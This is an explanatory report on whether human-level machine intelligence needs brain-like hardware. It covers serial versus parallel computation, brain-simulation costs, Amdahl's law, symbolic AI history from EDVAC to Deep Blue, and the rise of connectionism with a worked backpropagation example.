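# Serial, parallel and brain-like computers: does human-level machine intelligence need hardware built like a brain?

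## Serial, parallel and brain-like computers, and what the claim says

A serial computer carries out operations one after another, so each can use the result of the last, while a parallel computer carries out many at the same time. The ordinary computer began as a serial machine, whereas the brain is massively parallel. Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* gives round figures of more than 86 billion nerve cells (neurons), which work side by side, and about 100 trillion connections (synapses) between them. Each neuron is slow, though, taking about a millisecond to produce a spike, the brief electrical pulse it uses to signal to other neurons. A transistor on a modern chip switches in well under a billionth of a second.

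Since the 1940s people have drawn conclusions about machine intelligence from this difference. The boldest is that human-level machine intelligence requires hardware built like a brain, which this report calls the hardware claim. Human-level intelligence means performance equal to people's across the range of intellectual tasks. The claim can be read in different ways, depending on what "requires" means and which features of a brain the hardware is supposed to share.

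### One task on three machines

A doorbell camera with a million-pixel picture, for example, should ring when somebody comes to the door. A simple method is to compare each pixel's brightness with its brightness a moment earlier, count the pixels that changed, and ring the bell if the count is high.

Most computers follow the von Neumann architecture, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory. In the simplest version, the processor fetches the old and new brightness of point 1, compares them, adds one to the count if they differ, and moves on to point 2. A million points take a million rounds. Every number has to be moved from the memory to the processor, which often takes longer than the comparison.

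A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is also a conventional digital chip, but it does thousands of arithmetic operations at once. It can compare thousands of points together because the comparisons are all alike and none depends on another. Engineers call this SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data", and the textbook chapter *Historical Perspective* traces it back to an early large multiprocessor, the Illiac IV. The chip can also count the changed points in parallel by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, instead of keeping a running total, where each step needs the previous total. A million numbers take twenty rounds. This is the calculation's serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. If each unit can add only two numbers at a time, having more units will not shorten the chain.

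Neuromorphic hardware copies features of nervous systems, such as spikes and memory placed beside computation. On a neuromorphic chip, each point of the picture could have its own small unit, which stores the last brightness and sends a spike only when the brightness changes. While the porch is empty, almost no spikes move through the chip. A visitor sets off a burst of spikes, and a unit that collects them rings the bell once enough have arrived. All three machines ring the bell for the same visitors, but they differ in how much time and energy they use and how much data they move.

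### The algorithm and the hardware

A neural network is a program or device made of many simple connected units. It learns the strengths of the connections, called weights, from data. It can run on a serial processor, which reads the weights from a table, multiplies each input of unit 1 by its weight, adds up the products, applies the unit's rule, and then moves on to unit 2. A program that follows explicit rules can also run on parallel hardware. A chess program, for example, can examine many positions at once, and an essay from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, lists this kind of search among the parts of AI that divide well between processors. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue ran on special-purpose chips, but Lavdevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) point out in *The hardware is the software* that its algorithm was not particularly brain-like.

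So a neural network's success is evidence for an algorithm that somewhat resembles the brain. It supports the hardware claim only if the network also needed unusual hardware.

The separation is not complete. Lavdevant and colleagues, who are engineering physicists, argue that the available hardware has shaped modern AI more than neuroscience has, because the algorithms that succeed tend to be those that make good use of the machines people already own. Deep neural networks, for example, consist largely of multiplying large grids of numbers, which GPUs do very well. But brains signal with ions and chemical transmitters, while chips use electrons, and the speeds and distances involved are very different. A structure that suits one material may therefore be inefficient in the other. Even if hardware matters as much as these physicists think, the best hardware for an intelligent silicon machine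 could look rather unlike a brain.

### Two versions of the claim

The in-principle version of the hardware claim is that no conventional computer could reach human-level intelligence, however large it was and however long it ran. The weaker, in-practice version is that a conventional computer might reach it, but would be too slow or use too much power.

A conventional machine with human-level intelligence would refute the in-principle version of the claim, even if it took a century to answer a question. But a machine that slow would illustrate the in-practice version. Whether the in-practice version is true can also change over time, because a computation that was infeasible in 1985 can be routine forty years later.

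Neither version is about consciousness. Someone can believe that only brain-like hardware could have experiences and still accept that an ordinary computer could match people at every intellectual task.

### The simulation argument

The main argument against the in-principle version is that a serial computer can compute whatever a digital parallel machine computes, given enough time and memory. To prove this, suppose a parallel machine has a million units and a common clock. At each tick, every unit reads the states of the units connected to it and computes its new state by a fixed rule. To reproduce one tick, the serial computer keeps two tables, "now" and "next". It looks up the states of unit 1's neighbours in "now", applies the rule and writes the result in "next". After it has done the same for every other unit, "next" becomes "now". (With only one table, unit 2 might read unit 1's new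 state a tick too early.) After each round, the serial computer holds exactly the same states as the parallel machine. If the units have no common clock, the serial computer can keep a list of coming events with their times and always process the earliest one next.

The serial machine takes longer. With N units and c operations per unit, it must do N × c operations in sequence for each tick, while the parallel machine needs only the time for c operations. The argument therefore does not address whether brain-like hardware is needed in practice, for either speed or energy.

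A digital neuromorphic chip is a digital parallel machine, so a laptop with enough memory could compute everything the chip computes. Anyone who defends the in-principle version of the claim must therefore have some other kind of hardware in mind, perhaps living tissue or an analog device whose signals vary continuously.

A brain is not a digital machine either, and the argument applies to it only if some computable process can reproduce, closely enough, the brain activity on which intelligence depends. The Church-Turing thesis does not show that such a process exists, although writers sometimes cite it for this purpose. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape one step at a time. One common formulation of the thesis, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can carry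 out every effective computation, meaning one that a person could do by mechanically following a method with pencil and paper. This leaves open whether such methods can reproduce the behavior of every physical object. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) quotes the encyclopedia's point that it does not follow from the thesis that a Turing machine can simulate the brain.

Jack Copeland, another philosopher, calls the mistaken inference the Church-Turing fallacy. It is common enough to appear in reference works. In the Brains Blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a contributor to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy of Science* complains that he found a sentence in his own entry on AI inferring from Turing's thesis that mental processes can be reproduced.

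Copeland's point shows that the premise needs support of its own, but gives no reason to think it false. Neuroscientists already describe neurons with equations that computers can solve approximately, and brains are noisy, so a useful copy need not be perfect. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites a proposal by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom to tolerate any error smaller than the variation a brain shows when the same trial is repeated. These points make computability a reasonable working assumption, though nobody has confirmed it by building a faithful model of a human brain. An opponent would have to identify some activity that matters for intelligence and that no computation can approximate.

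In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram suspects that efficient human-like thinking does not need parallel or otherwise non-standard hardware, though he allows that looking at the brain might suggest it does. He points out that aeroplanes fly without copying birds, and he expects people to find algorithms that have the same basic functions as human thought and run satisfactorily on standard sequential computers. The analogy is his only argument for this in that passage.

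### How long would a simulated brain take?

A rough calculation, using illustrative figures chosen for easy arithmetic, shows that the practical difficulty is speed. If a brain has 10^14 synapses, each handling one event a second, and each event counts as one operation, then simulating one second of brain activity takes 10^14 operations. A processor that does 10^10 operations a second needs 10^4 seconds, or nearly three hours, for each simulated second. A simulated day would take 27 years. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second needs only 0.1 seconds, so it would run ten times faster than the brain if arithmetic were the only limit.

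Counting one operation per event probably understates the computation needed, and the total leaves out the neurons themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, which for 86 billion neurons adds between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 operations per simulated second. More biologically detailed models need far more operations, and published estimates for a whole human brain span fifteen orders of magnitude.

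Even with the generous count, memory would slow the fast chip down. If each synapse's weight takes one byte, the weights take up 100 terabytes. A processor in LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has 32 gigabytes of fast memory that can deliver about 4 terabytes a second. If all 100 terabytes could fit in memory of that speed, reading each weight once would still take 25 seconds, or 250 times as long as the arithmetic.

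Engineers call this mismatch the memory wall, and it has grown for decades. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over twenty years peak computing power grew 60,000-fold, while bandwidth grew 100-fold for main memory and 30-fold for the links between chips. The gap is still widening in recent AI hardware. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), peak arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 chip to its B200, while memory bandwidth rose about fourfold.

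This is the best practical reason to put memory beside computation, as brains do. But a chip can have that feature without the rest of a brain's design. The company Cerebras sells a machine-learning processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of memory on it. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses another machine-learning chip, the IPU, to simulate spiking neurons, because it has plenty of memory next to each core and flexible software. The paper notes that the neuromorphic chips Loihi and TrueNorth restrict how neurons can behave and how precisely their weights can be set.

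Simulations on the scale of the worked example now run on conventional processors. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. The program sustained 24.44 × 10^15 operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' theoretical peak. Delivering a spike means looking up scattered entries in memory and doing very little arithmetic with each. The messages between processes are also small, averaging 357 bytes, while the links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes.

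Feng and colleagues also saved memory by using more arithmetic, which is plentiful. Their program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a seed number each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. The method requires synapses that never change, so the model does not learn. The paper gives running times but not how many seconds of brain activity they covered, so the model's speed relative to a living brain is unknown.

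A model of the right size is also not a working brain. Feng's team estimated the wiring between regions from brain scans and drew the individual connections at random. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said of a similar German project that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but cannot simulate the brain itself, in remarks that Tangermann repeats in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise regard missing biological data as a more fundamental limit than hardware. If such a model failed to produce intelligence, we would therefore learn little about whether the computer was the wrong kind.

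### Amdahl's law

Feng's team could divide its simulation among 11.2 million cores, but many tasks do not divide so well. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that cannot be divided among processors soon limits the speed of the whole. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in typical computing work managed data, and these apparently had to run one after another. Even if programmers halved that share or did slightly better, parallel hardware could speed up the work by only five to seven times.

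The formula now known as Amdahl's law appears in a reply by Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*:

Speed-up = 1 / (s + p/N)

Here s is the share of a single processor's time spent on serial work, p is the remaining share (so s + p = 1), and N is the number of processors. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor and 5% of it is serial. With 95 processors, the other 95 minutes of work take one minute, so the job takes six minutes. With a million processors, it still takes a little over five. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times.

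Gustafson, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, accepted the algebra but objected that people rarely buy a larger machine to run the same problem. They run a larger problem, and the part that grows is usually the parallel part. His group obtained speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 with 1,024 processors on three physics problems that grew with the machine. If serial work takes 5% of the time on the parallel machine, his method gives a speed-up of about 973, while Amdahl's formula with a 5% serial share gives just under 20.

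Brain simulation scales well even by Amdahl's stricter measure, which keeps the size of the problem fixed. When Feng and colleagues ran the same whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, they got 94% of the ideal fourfold speedup. The time steps must still be computed one after another, but at the usual length of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulated second has only 10,000 of them.

It is less clear whether intelligence in general divides so well. The Foresight Institute essay applies Amdahl's law, arguing that many processors will help if being intelligent is a parallel task, but not much if it is strongly serial. The essay takes the brain as a good reason to expect that the task is parallel. The brain does show that a highly parallel route to intelligence exists, but other routes may have a different balance, and some intellectual work unavoidably involves long chains of dependent steps. In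 a long calculation where every line uses the line before, a fast serial processor has the advantage over any number of slow parallel ones.

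## 1945–1997: symbolic programs on serial computers

Engineers made the first stored-program computers serial mainly to save parts. In June 1945 von Neumann described the plan for one such machine in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. Its switches were vacuum tubes, which were bulky and hot and often failed. Earlier calculating machines had slower switches, so their designers used extra parts to overlap the steps of each calculation and save time. A tube reacts in about a millionth of a second, and von Neumann concluded that the new machine should never do two operations at once if that would take significantly more parts. To add two 30-digit binary numbers, for example, a serial machine can send the digits through a single adding circuit one pair at a time, storing the carry between pairs, while a parallel machine needs 30 such circuits.

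John von Neumann drew the EDVAC's circuits with idealised neurons borrowed from a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. So he had the brain in mind when he chose a serial design, which he did for cost and reliability.

### Von Neumann's comparison

A decade later, von Neumann (1958) directly compared neurons with electronic parts in *The Computer & the Brain*. He wrote the book for lectures at Yale in the spring of 1956, according to his wife Klara's preface, reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. Its figures therefore describe the tubes and transistors of the mid-1950s.

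| | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until it can act again | about 10^-2 seconds | 10^-6 to 10^-7 seconds | electronics, by 10^4 to 10^5 |
| Volume per component | 10^-7 cubic cm | 10 to 100 cubic cm | neuron, by 10^8 to 10^9 |
| Power per component | 10^-9 watts | 5 to 10 watts (tube), 0.1 watts (transistor) | neuron, by roughly 10^8 to 10^9 |

Von Neumann divided neurons' advantage in size by their disadvantage in speed and found that they perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as electronic parts of the same total volume or power. He also expected an efficient brain to use its many slow neurons at the same time, and an efficient computer to use its few fast parts over and over.

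This argument depends on the cost of components, which has fallen. A large chip now holds more than 100 billion transistors. By von Neumann's reasoning, engineers should move towards parallel machines when parts are this small and cheap, and GPUs are one result.

He warned that the division was too simple, because designers cannot always replace serial operation with parallel. When steps depend on each other, a parallel version may be impossible or require a different method. Replacing parallel operation with serial usually takes more memory, as the "now" and "next" tables in the simulation argument do.

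Von Neumann also expected brains to work differently from computers because nerve signals are less precise. A nerve signals the strength of a stimulus by how often it fires, usually 50 to 200 times a second. Counting 100 pulses in a second fixes the rate to about one part in 100, and he estimated that nerve signals are precise to two or three decimal digits. Computers of his time worked with ten or twelve, because errors grow during a long calculation. If every step doubles the error it receives, an error of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the answer after about ten steps, while an error of one part in 10^12 takes about forty. He inferred that the brain's processes have less "logical depth", meaning fewer steps in series. The retina, for instance, reorganises an image in only three steps. In return, the brain's signals are more reliable, because losing a pulse barely changes a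 firing rate, while losing a digit can make a number meaningless.

The brain is partly serial. When a player returns a tennis serve, signals pass from the eye to the brain and then through the spinal cord to the muscles, with many cells active in parallel at each stage (*Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient*, Nautilus).

People can also follow proofs with hundreds of steps. Von Neumann suggested that mathematics may be a secondary language that runs on top of whatever language the nervous system uses. He compared this to Turing's result that one computer can imitate another if given suitable instructions. If he was right, a program that reasons in the style of written mathematics copies only the secondary language.

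### How a symbolic program reasons

Symbolic AI, which consists of programs that reason by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols, began in the 1950s. A small program for diagnosing a car might have three rules and start with three facts in its memory: the starter is silent, the headlights are dim, and there are jump leads in the boot.

1. If the starter is silent and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
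2. If the battery is flat and there are jump leads in the boot, then advise a jump start.
3. If the starter is silent and the headlights are bright, then the starter motor is faulty.

The program looks up each condition of rule 1 in its memory, finds both, and prepares to add a new fact, "the battery is flat". Rule 2 fails on the first pass because that fact is not there yet, and rule 3 fails because the headlights are dim. On the second pass, the program finds both of rule 2's conditions and prints its advice.

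A parallel computer could test all three rules at once, but rule 2 can't apply until rule 1 has, so the serial depth is still two passes.

The program's results depend only on which symbols match. If a programmer replaced "battery" with "G37" everywhere, the program would run exactly as before. It also has no information beyond its rules. If the headlights look dim because they are covered in mud, the program still diagnoses a battery fault, unless someone has written a rule about mud.

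### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, thought that this kind of processing was the basis of all intelligence. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976, they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines physical patterns into expressions and can create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the machine can carry out. They hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

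"Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organised to show general intelligence, meaning intelligent action with the same scope as people's. An ordinary computer with enough memory is such a system, so this half of the hypothesis contradicts the in-principle version of the hardware claim. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. This restricts how an intelligent system is organised, but not what it is made of or how many operations it does at once.

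Newell and Simon nevertheless treated intelligence as practically serial. They argued that a system with limited resources can do so little in any short moment that one might as well think of it as doing one thing at a time. At the end of the lecture, they describe all symbol systems as condemned to serial search (read aloud in a podcast by the programmer Eric Normand, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*). This claim does not follow from the hypothesis, and it is hard to reconcile with the brain, which has limited resources but does billions of things in a short moment.

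They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim, supported by working programs and by models of how people solve puzzles. The strength of the hypothesis depends on what counts as a symbol. *Physical symbol system* reports an objection by David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau that if any signal in a computer is a symbol, even a single 0 or 1, the hypothesis means only that intelligence can be digitised. On that reading, a neural network running on a laptop would confirm it. The hypothesis is a distinctive claim about AI only if symbols have to stand for things, as the word "battery" does.

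### Successes and failures

The early programs did best at tasks that people find intellectually hard. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist (1956) proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. Later programs planned by comparing the current situation with the goal and searching for an action that would reduce the difference.

MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules about infections, is among the best-tested symbolic programs. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN and to human prescribers. Eight specialists then judged the treatments without knowing where each came from. They found 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for each of the five Stanford faculty specialists who prescribed for the same cases.

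But MYCIN could handle only what its rules covered. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, pointed out in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that it would prescribe a cholera patient two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of dehydration. MYCIN had no rule about this danger and no general knowledge of what happens to a sick person over two weeks.

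Programs did much worse at seeing, moving and understanding speech. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, used a program that located obstacles in the camera's pictures, built a three-dimensional map and planned a path around the obstacles. Hans Moravec, who wrote the program, reported in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (1983) that the cart moved one metre every ten to fifteen minutes. It completed several 20-metre courses in about five hours each and failed on others. Outdoors, shadows moved by as much as half a metre while the computer processed the pictures, and the program mistook the shadows' sharp edges for fixed features.

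### Moravec and Dreyfus

Moravec later gave an evolutionary explanation for this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988) he observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers much more easily than a one-year-old at perception and movement. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and has produced large, efficient neural machinery for them that people are unaware of. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly, so it seems difficult to us and a computer does not need much power to compete.

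In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) he tried to quantify this. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it would take about 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 for the whole brain. Research computers in the Cart's time ran at about 10^6. A computer running at 10^9 could have planned each metre of the Cart's journey in about a second.

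Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain computes as efficiently as the retina and that volume is a fair measure of computation, so it could be wrong by a large factor. But the gap between 10^6 and 10^14 is so large that his main point would hold even if the estimate were considerably off.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, attributed the trouble to the programs' reliance on rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that everyday skill does not consist of following rules, even unconscious ones. Any rule has exceptions, and somebody has to recognise when one applies. If a program does this with a further rule, that rule has exceptions too, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and lifetime of practice make some features of a situation stand out as relevant before they start reasoning.

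Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, traced the symbolic view back through centuries of philosophy in the 1988 *Daedalus* issue *Artificial Intelligence*. Descartes and Leibniz assumed that understanding means breaking the world into simple elements and combining symbols for them. The brothers wrote that Newell and Simon made this assumption testable.

The regress is a serious difficulty for hand-written rules but a weaker argument against computers, because a program can learn from examples which features matter without anybody stating a rule. Dreyfus was also too pessimistic about particular tasks. He wrote dismissively of chess programs in 1965 and lost a game to one, Mac Hack, two years later.

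### Deep Blue

Dreyfus pointed out that people "zero in" on a promising part of the chessboard, while chess programs count out possible moves. Newell and Simon had noticed the same difference, writing that the strongest players seldom consider more than about 100 branches when choosing a move. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by counting out moves on an enormous scale.

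The program chose its moves by a fully explicit procedure. It searched through its possible moves, Kasparov's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. At the end of each line it scored the position using features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, which the team had chosen with help from chess experts. It then worked backwards, selecting at each step the move with the best score for the side whose turn it was.

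Deep Blue's hardware was highly parallel. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, the machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips could examine about a billion positions a second at best. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), in *Deep Blue*, report an average of 126 million during the match. A chess search does not divide perfectly among processors, because the result for one move often makes it unnecessary to examine another. Even so, the machine examined more than 20 billion positions in three minutes.

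*So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* describes how the IBM team also improved the software and enlarged its library of grandmaster games, but put even more effort into speed. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chess chip does for one position. By that estimate, Deep Blue's average speed in the match was equivalent to about 5 × 10^12 instructions a second, or 5,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. But the chips could only be used for chess, and a member of the team had to move the pieces.

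Deep Blue ran a symbolic program on a parallel machine that did not work like a brain. A serial computer could have found the same moves, but far too slowly for tournament play.

### Why the programs failed

Serial hardware, hand-written rules and a lack of computing power could each explain the failures, and researchers at the time disagreed about which mattered most. A program that gives a wrong answer will give the same wrong answer on a parallel machine, only sooner, so parallel hardware would not have corrected MYCIN's treatment for cholera. The Cart failed differently, because it was too slow, and its trouble with shadows shows that slowness can itself cause mistakes.

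Chess allowed a fairly clean test of the effect of computing power, because programmers could keep the method fixed and let the program search further. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, with one looking one move further ahead. Over much of the range he tested, the extra move added around 200 chess rating points, enough to win about three games in four.

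Most problems offered no such steady return. In a report on British AI research, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of combinations grows rapidly as a problem gets larger. With 35 possible moves in each position, looking two moves further multiplies the work by 35 × 35, or 1,225, so a thousand processors extend an exhaustive search by less than two moves. The Dreyfus brothers quote David Rumelhart and David Zipser, who worked on neural networks, as saying that the explosion eventually limits parallel and serial methods alike. In the same issue of Daedalus, Seymour Papert of MIT warned that neural networks scale as badly as brute-force search.

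Speech recognition provides the best evidence about hand-written rules, because researchers changed the method but kept using conventional computers. Hearsay-II, built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, combined modules of hand-written knowledge about sounds, words and grammar. SPHINX, a later program from the same university, learned the statistics of speech sounds from recordings. *An Overview of the SPHINX Speech Recognition System* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports that it recognised 94% of words in continuous speech from people it had not heard before, with a 997-word vocabulary and a simple grammar that limited which words could follow each other. Without the grammar, it recognised 71%. Computers had also become faster, so the improvement was not due to learning alone, but it did not require brain-like hardware.

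Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was the most determined test of whether hand-written knowledge could give a computer common sense. Lenat's *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* reported in 1995 that his team had spent about a hundred person-years and entered roughly a million statements by hand. Cyc still had nothing like a person's everyday understanding. Lenat could argue that it needed more statements, but nobody knew how many would be enough.

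The evidence from this period therefore suggests that hand-written rules were the main obstacle, and that too little computing power was nearly as important for programs that handled pictures or sound. It gives little support to the idea that serial operation was itself the obstacle. The two main explanations were hard to separate, though, because a program that learns from examples needs far more computation than one that applies a few hundred rules. In the 1980s, one way to get more computation was to connect many processors, and researchers who were reviving neural networks had their own reasons for wanting such machines.

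## 1980–1995: the argument that intelligence needs parallel, brain-like machines

In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, two computer scientists at the University of Rochester, argued that neurons are too slow for a brain to work like a serial computer. Their paper, *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, also helped give its name to connectionism, a movement which holds that thinking is best explained and built as activity in neural networks. McClelland (1988) credits Feldman with the term "connectionist models".

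### The 100-step argument

People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987), Feldman, Fanty and colleagues put the basic computing speed of a neuron at a few milliseconds. If each neural step takes five milliseconds, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row in that half second. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and were much less general. So the brain must do a great deal in each step, with very many neurons active at once.

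The slow firing of neurons also limits how much one can send to another. A neuron firing 200 times a second produces at most 20 pulses in a tenth of a second, so the pulse count carries less than five bits. That is far too little to describe a scene, so Feldman's group concluded that the critical information must lie in the connections between neurons.

The brain also has too few neurons for some parallel methods. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. A million points can be joined in pairs by about 5 × 10^11 different lines, but the brain has only about 10^11 neurons, so it cannot have a separate neuron for every line the eye might see.

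The group used the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, to show how a network can avoid a long search. People see the cube in either of two ways, with one corner or another nearest to them. The network has 26 units and 138 links. Two units stand for the two readings of the whole cube, and the others stand for details such as which of two corners is closer. Units that fit the same reading excite each other, and units that contradict each other inhibit each other. If the units for one reading become slightly more active than the others, they reinforce one another and suppress the rest until the network settles on that reading. The network adjusts all the details in every round, whereas a serial program might try combinations of them one by one.

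One reply to the 100-step argument is that a step has no fixed size. The philosopher Ron Mallon gives the example of pressing a "print" button, which is one step for the user and many for the computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, add that chemical processes in a neuron's input branches run at many different speeds, and that nobody knew which of them mattered for thought. They conclude that the 100-step constraint rules nothing out.

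That goes too far. To fit a program of a million instructions into 100 steps, each step would have to do the work of 10,000 instructions, and slow cells would most likely do this by having many of them work at once. But Fodor and Pylyshyn are more convincing when they point out that symbolic programs can also run in parallel. The car-diagnosis program in the previous section could test all its rules at once and needed only two passes. The argument is therefore evidence against a serial brain but not against a symbolic one.

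The 100-step argument has much less force against serial computers. A processor that does 10^9 operations a second can do 5 × 10^8 in sequence in the half second that a brain takes to do 100 steps. To draw a conclusion about machines, a connectionist must add that recognising a picture takes more total work than a fast serial machine can do in that time. This was true of the machines of 1982, but it depends on the price and speed of components. Feldman and colleagues thought wiring was a more serious limit for artificial systems than speed, because a neuron can connect to thousands of others, while a component on a conventional chip seldom fed more than about six.

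The 100-step limit also applies only to quick responses. Someone who thinks about a problem for a minute has time for 12,000 steps of five milliseconds each.

### Parallel Distributed Processing

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume book by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues, made connectionism famous. Seymour Papert recalled in Daedalus that even at the end of 1985 he would not have believed that connectionism was about to dominate discussion of AI. *Perceptrons*, his 1969 book with Marvin Minsky, had contributed to its earlier decline. The book proved serious limits on one-layer networks, and many people took it as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert wrote that it had shown much less than that, and admitted that there had been some hostility behind it.

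In Feldman's cube network, each unit stands for one thing. Plunkett (1988), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, contrasts this with the approach of Rumelhart's group, in which knowledge is spread across the system. A concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can stand for ten things if each thing has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 patterns. Similar things can have similar patterns. If the patterns for "robin" and "sparrow" share most of their active units, a network that learns that robins fly has learned most of what it needs to generalize to sparrows.

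A network with a middle layer can also do things that the one-layer networks in *Perceptrons* could not. Take a staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Let 1 stand for up and 0 for down. A single unit multiplies each switch's value by a weight, adds the results, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights will work:

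- With both switches down, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so the threshold cannot be less than 0.
- With only one switch up, the unit must turn on, so each weight by itself must exceed the threshold.
- With both switches up, the total is the sum of the two weights, which exceeds the threshold as well. The unit turns on when it should be off.

Two extra units between the switches and the output solve the problem. One turns on if at least one switch is up, and the other turns on only if both are. The output unit gives the first a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5. If one switch is up, the total is 1 and the light goes on. If both are up, the total is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light stays off.

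The units in the middle are called hidden units. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which lets a network learn suitable weights for them from examples. The method needs units whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, such as output = 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the unit's total input. Suppose both switches are up, so the right answer is 0, and the hidden units produce 0.8 and 0.6. If the output unit gives them weights of 1 and −0.5, its total input is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its output is 0.62. One round of learning goes as follows.

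1. The program calculates how fast the error grows as the output unit's total grows. If the error is half the square of the difference from the right answer, this is 0.62 × 0.62 × (1 − 0.62), or 0.146.
2. It multiplies this by each hidden unit's output, which gives 0.117 and 0.088, and subtracts the results from the two weights. They become 0.883 and −0.588.
3. It passes the 0.146 back through the old weights to find how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. For the first, this is 0.146 × 1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.023. For the second, it is 0.146 × −0.5 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6), or −0.018.
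4. Both switches have the value 1, so the program lowers each weight from a switch to the first hidden unit by 0.023 and raises each weight to the second by 0.018.

With the same switches up, the output is 0.58 instead of 0.62. After many rounds with all four switch settings, the network usually gets every case right, but it can get stuck with weights that no small change improves.

Nobody has to decide in advance what the hidden units should detect. Smolensky points out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that these units are neither inputs nor outputs, so training never specifies their values. This was a practical answer to Hubert Dreyfus's complaint that programmers could not write down which features of a situation matter.

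The method worked on larger problems too. *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) gives NETtalk as an example, a network that Terrence Sejnowski had built with Charles Rosenberg to pronounce English text. It took in seven letters at a time and had 80 hidden units. After training on a conventional computer with a transcript of a child's speech, it produced the right sound for about 95% of the letters in that text and 78% in a continuation that was not in its training data.

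Connectionists also stressed that brains and networks survive damage. This requires spare units. The staircase network has none, so if it loses its second hidden unit, the light stays on when both switches are up. But if a unit adds up a thousand similar contributions, losing ten changes the total by only about 1%. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the contents of ordinary computer memory can also be spread over a wide area, and that a network survives physical damage only if its units are in different places. A network simulated on one processor stops when the processor does. Tolerance of damage is a good reason to build parallel machines for places where nobody can repair them, but a fragile computer could be just as intelligent while it works.

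### Networks and the structure of thought

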